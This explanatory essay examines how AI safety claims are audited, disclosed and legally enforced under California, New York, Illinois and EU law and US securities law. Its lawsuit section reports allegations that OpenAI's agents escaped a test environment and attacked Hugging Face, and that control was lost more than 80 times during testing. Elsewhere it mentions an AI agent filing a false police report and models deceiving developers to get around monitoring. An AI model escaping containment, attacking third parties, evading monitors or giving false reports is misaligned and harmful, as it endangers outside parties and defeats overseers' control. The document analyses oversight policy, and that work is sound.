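| Who | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system, the purpose of the test and when the findings will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | Access to the model, time, funding and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the auditor was chosen and paid | 0.15 |
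| Review | Independent review, contact details and a way to request corrections | 1.10 |

No report received full marks for access or integrity. All seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and government safety institutes) scored zero for integrity, so readers couldn't learn from them how the evaluators were selected or paid. This omission matters because independence is these organisations' main advantage over the developer. Practice has since improved in some respects. For example, METR's October 2026 assessment includes an account of redacted evidence.

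The scores measure only how thorough the reports are. For example, an auditor who states that nobody reviewed the work and explains why gets full marks for that item.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that might lose it the next contract. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties to the company, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they know the practical problems but may also benefit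 from a larger market for such assessments.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides the best evidence that payment matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors were paid from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment alone contributed.

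AI auditing would be harder to organise this way. Few people could repeat an audit of a leading AI company, whereas an inspector can repeat a pollution measurement cheaply. A central fund would also need someone to assign auditors with enough expertise and no recent ties to the company. People in this field often change employers. One contributor to a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

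According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. An audit can be useful even when the audited company pays for it, as with financial audits, but the result will depend heavily on how the state defines "independent" and whether anyone checks the auditors' work.

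### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new advanced model, a transparency report. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that the report must include the results of assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not specify a template or machine-readable format. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system card can satisfy the requirement, so developers can continue to write in prose.

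New York and Illinois have since passed laws that DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes as very similar to California's, except that Illinois requires an audit. Earlier California proposals also included audit requirements, but SB 53 did not, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
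|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from January 2028 | The Commission can evaluate models itself |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher |
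| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The EU comes closest to prescribing a structure. Its code of practice includes a documentation form with defined fields, such as a model's size and the energy used in training. But developers complete the form for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, and they don't have to publish it. The form is meant for people to read and has no schema like XBRL's.

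Much of what California receives is confidential as well. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that both these summaries and reports of safety incidents are exempt from public records requests. The office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. A developer may also redact trade secrets and security details from its public documents. It must describe what it removed as far as it safely can and keep the original text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

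The Carnegie report (Ziosi 2026, in *Trust but Verify*), whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends the basic approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them. It also concludes that California will need better evaluators and enough information about serious incidents. Both gaps matter because the state now mostly receives the company's own account.

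### False statements made in good faith

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. DLA Piper notes an exception for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances."

Suppose Birch said that its filter had covered every request, and honestly believed it. The statement would meet the good-faith condition, but whether it was reasonable would depend on what Birch had done to check. If nobody had looked at the filter's logs for eleven months, an investigator could argue that the statement was unreasonable. The exception protects careful companies from liability for honest errors, but it also means that an outsider can't establish a violation just by proving a statement false.

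A developer that writes its own commitments can also gain some legal protection by wording them vaguely. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had added the ones against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

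The exception was a late addition. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final law allows penalties of up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The law's stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be at least 3%. The EU can also fine a company for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, so an omission can be punishable even if every sentence in the answer is true.

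### Employees who report problems

Employees often know about an omission long before an auditor arrives. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

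SB 53's protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that the filter was off might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections also don't cover telling a journalist, so the information may reach only the state. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois law also creates confidential channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. The EU's general whistleblower directive now applies to breaches of the AI Act and in some circumstances protects people who go public.

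### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. No court has ruled on the allegations. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, according to the complaint.

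Bonta alleges in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled customers and the public with these assurances:

- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in research environments secure enough to prevent them from breaking out and causing damage.
- It ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

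OpenAI told the state that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it days later. But Bonta says OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds that OpenAI allegedly lacked the continuous monitoring its own safety framework calls for.

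A second alleged gap is in the number of incidents. Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, or OpenAI may still have been investigating some of the other incidents. The public can't tell because, Bonta alleges, the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

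The larger number came from the state's investigation. Bonta announced the investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on September 30. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a regulator with the legal power to demand records obtained a total but few of the records needed to check it.

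OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri called OpenAI's response to the attack "extensive and transparent", citing technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. The company also said it had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. In the quoted reply, OpenAI doesn't explain the difference between 27 and 80.

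Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the state's public nuisance law. The complaint's title page doesn't list SB 53. The older Unfair Competition Law doesn't require a statement to concern catastrophic risk, so it is easier to apply than SB 53 to everyday assurances about monitoring.

The state wants a court to order the two defendants to end the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend on what counts as a violation. If a court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, penalties would come to about $265,000. But in a 2022 case against Johnson & Johnson, a California appeals court counted individual misleading communications and upheld penalties of about $302 million. A widely read safety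 claim could therefore cost much more under this law than under SB 53.

Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders and cites incidents such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to Philadelphia's police. Private groups can't collect the law's civil penalties, but their suit may force the companies to hand over internal documents if it gets far enough.

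### Would another format have exposed the incidents sooner?

No reporting format could have revealed the Hugging Face attack while OpenAI was unaware of it, but better monitoring might have. According to Headwaters Wire, the attackers took roughly 17,600 actions by the complaint's count, or nearly 300 an hour, so there was probably plenty to detect. CyberScoop reports that evaluators including METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

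The difference between 27 and 80 is not like this, because OpenAI knew the larger number by the time it spoke to investigators. A public register with a field for the total number of incidents would have forced the company to publish that number, leave the field visibly empty or enter a false number. The register would need a clear definition of "loss of control" and separate fields for when each incident happened, when the company discovered it and who noticed it first. The last field would have been especially informative about monitoring in the Hugging Face case.

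California already has something like a short form for incident notices. Mayer Brown (2025) lists its four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. More importantly, many incidents may never qualify, and adding fields to the form would do little for those. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that caused actual harm.

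A lower threshold would produce many trivial reports, and companies might define incidents narrowly to keep their totals down. The state could reduce this undercounting by sampling internal alerts and checking which ones the company counted. That again requires access, but much less than a full audit.

### When safety statements enter a prospectus

Anthropic's S-1 filing of November 2026 made its warning that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold part of an offer to investors.

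Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in a registered offering can sue if the filing contained a material false statement when it took effect, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company was careless or intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated properly. This gives people outside the safety team a strong reason to ask for the evidence behind the filing's statements about risk.

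US securities law protects statements of opinion more than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can be misleading if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. If a company wrote in an offering document that it considered a risk low, and left out that its own central estimate was just short of the danger threshold, investors might have a claim. A system card with the same sentence would not normally carry this liability unless the company made the card part of the offering.

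A warning about the future can also mislead if the event has already happened. If Anthropic had passed its threshold by the time the filing took effect, "may imminently meet" would understate what had happened. METR had thought it plausible that models from July were already past the early warning level, so the exact definition and date of the threshold could matter in court. The September system card reported no sustained doubling, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the filing, because the pace may have changed in the two months between them.

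SEC staff can question a draft filing and ask for changes, and they later publish their letters and the company's replies. Outsiders may learn from these letters what the staff found missing. But the staff are experts in disclosure, not AI. The risk warnings are also ordinary prose, and the machine-readable tags on a company's accounts don't cover them.

The law also protects only investors, who can recover money only if the shares lose value and the facts at issue matter to an investment decision. A weakness that helps someone make a weapon might matter enormously to the public but have little effect on the share price until someone exploits it. Companies may also respond to the threat of lawsuits by listing every conceivable danger, which would make it hard for readers to tell which warnings describe something that is already happening.
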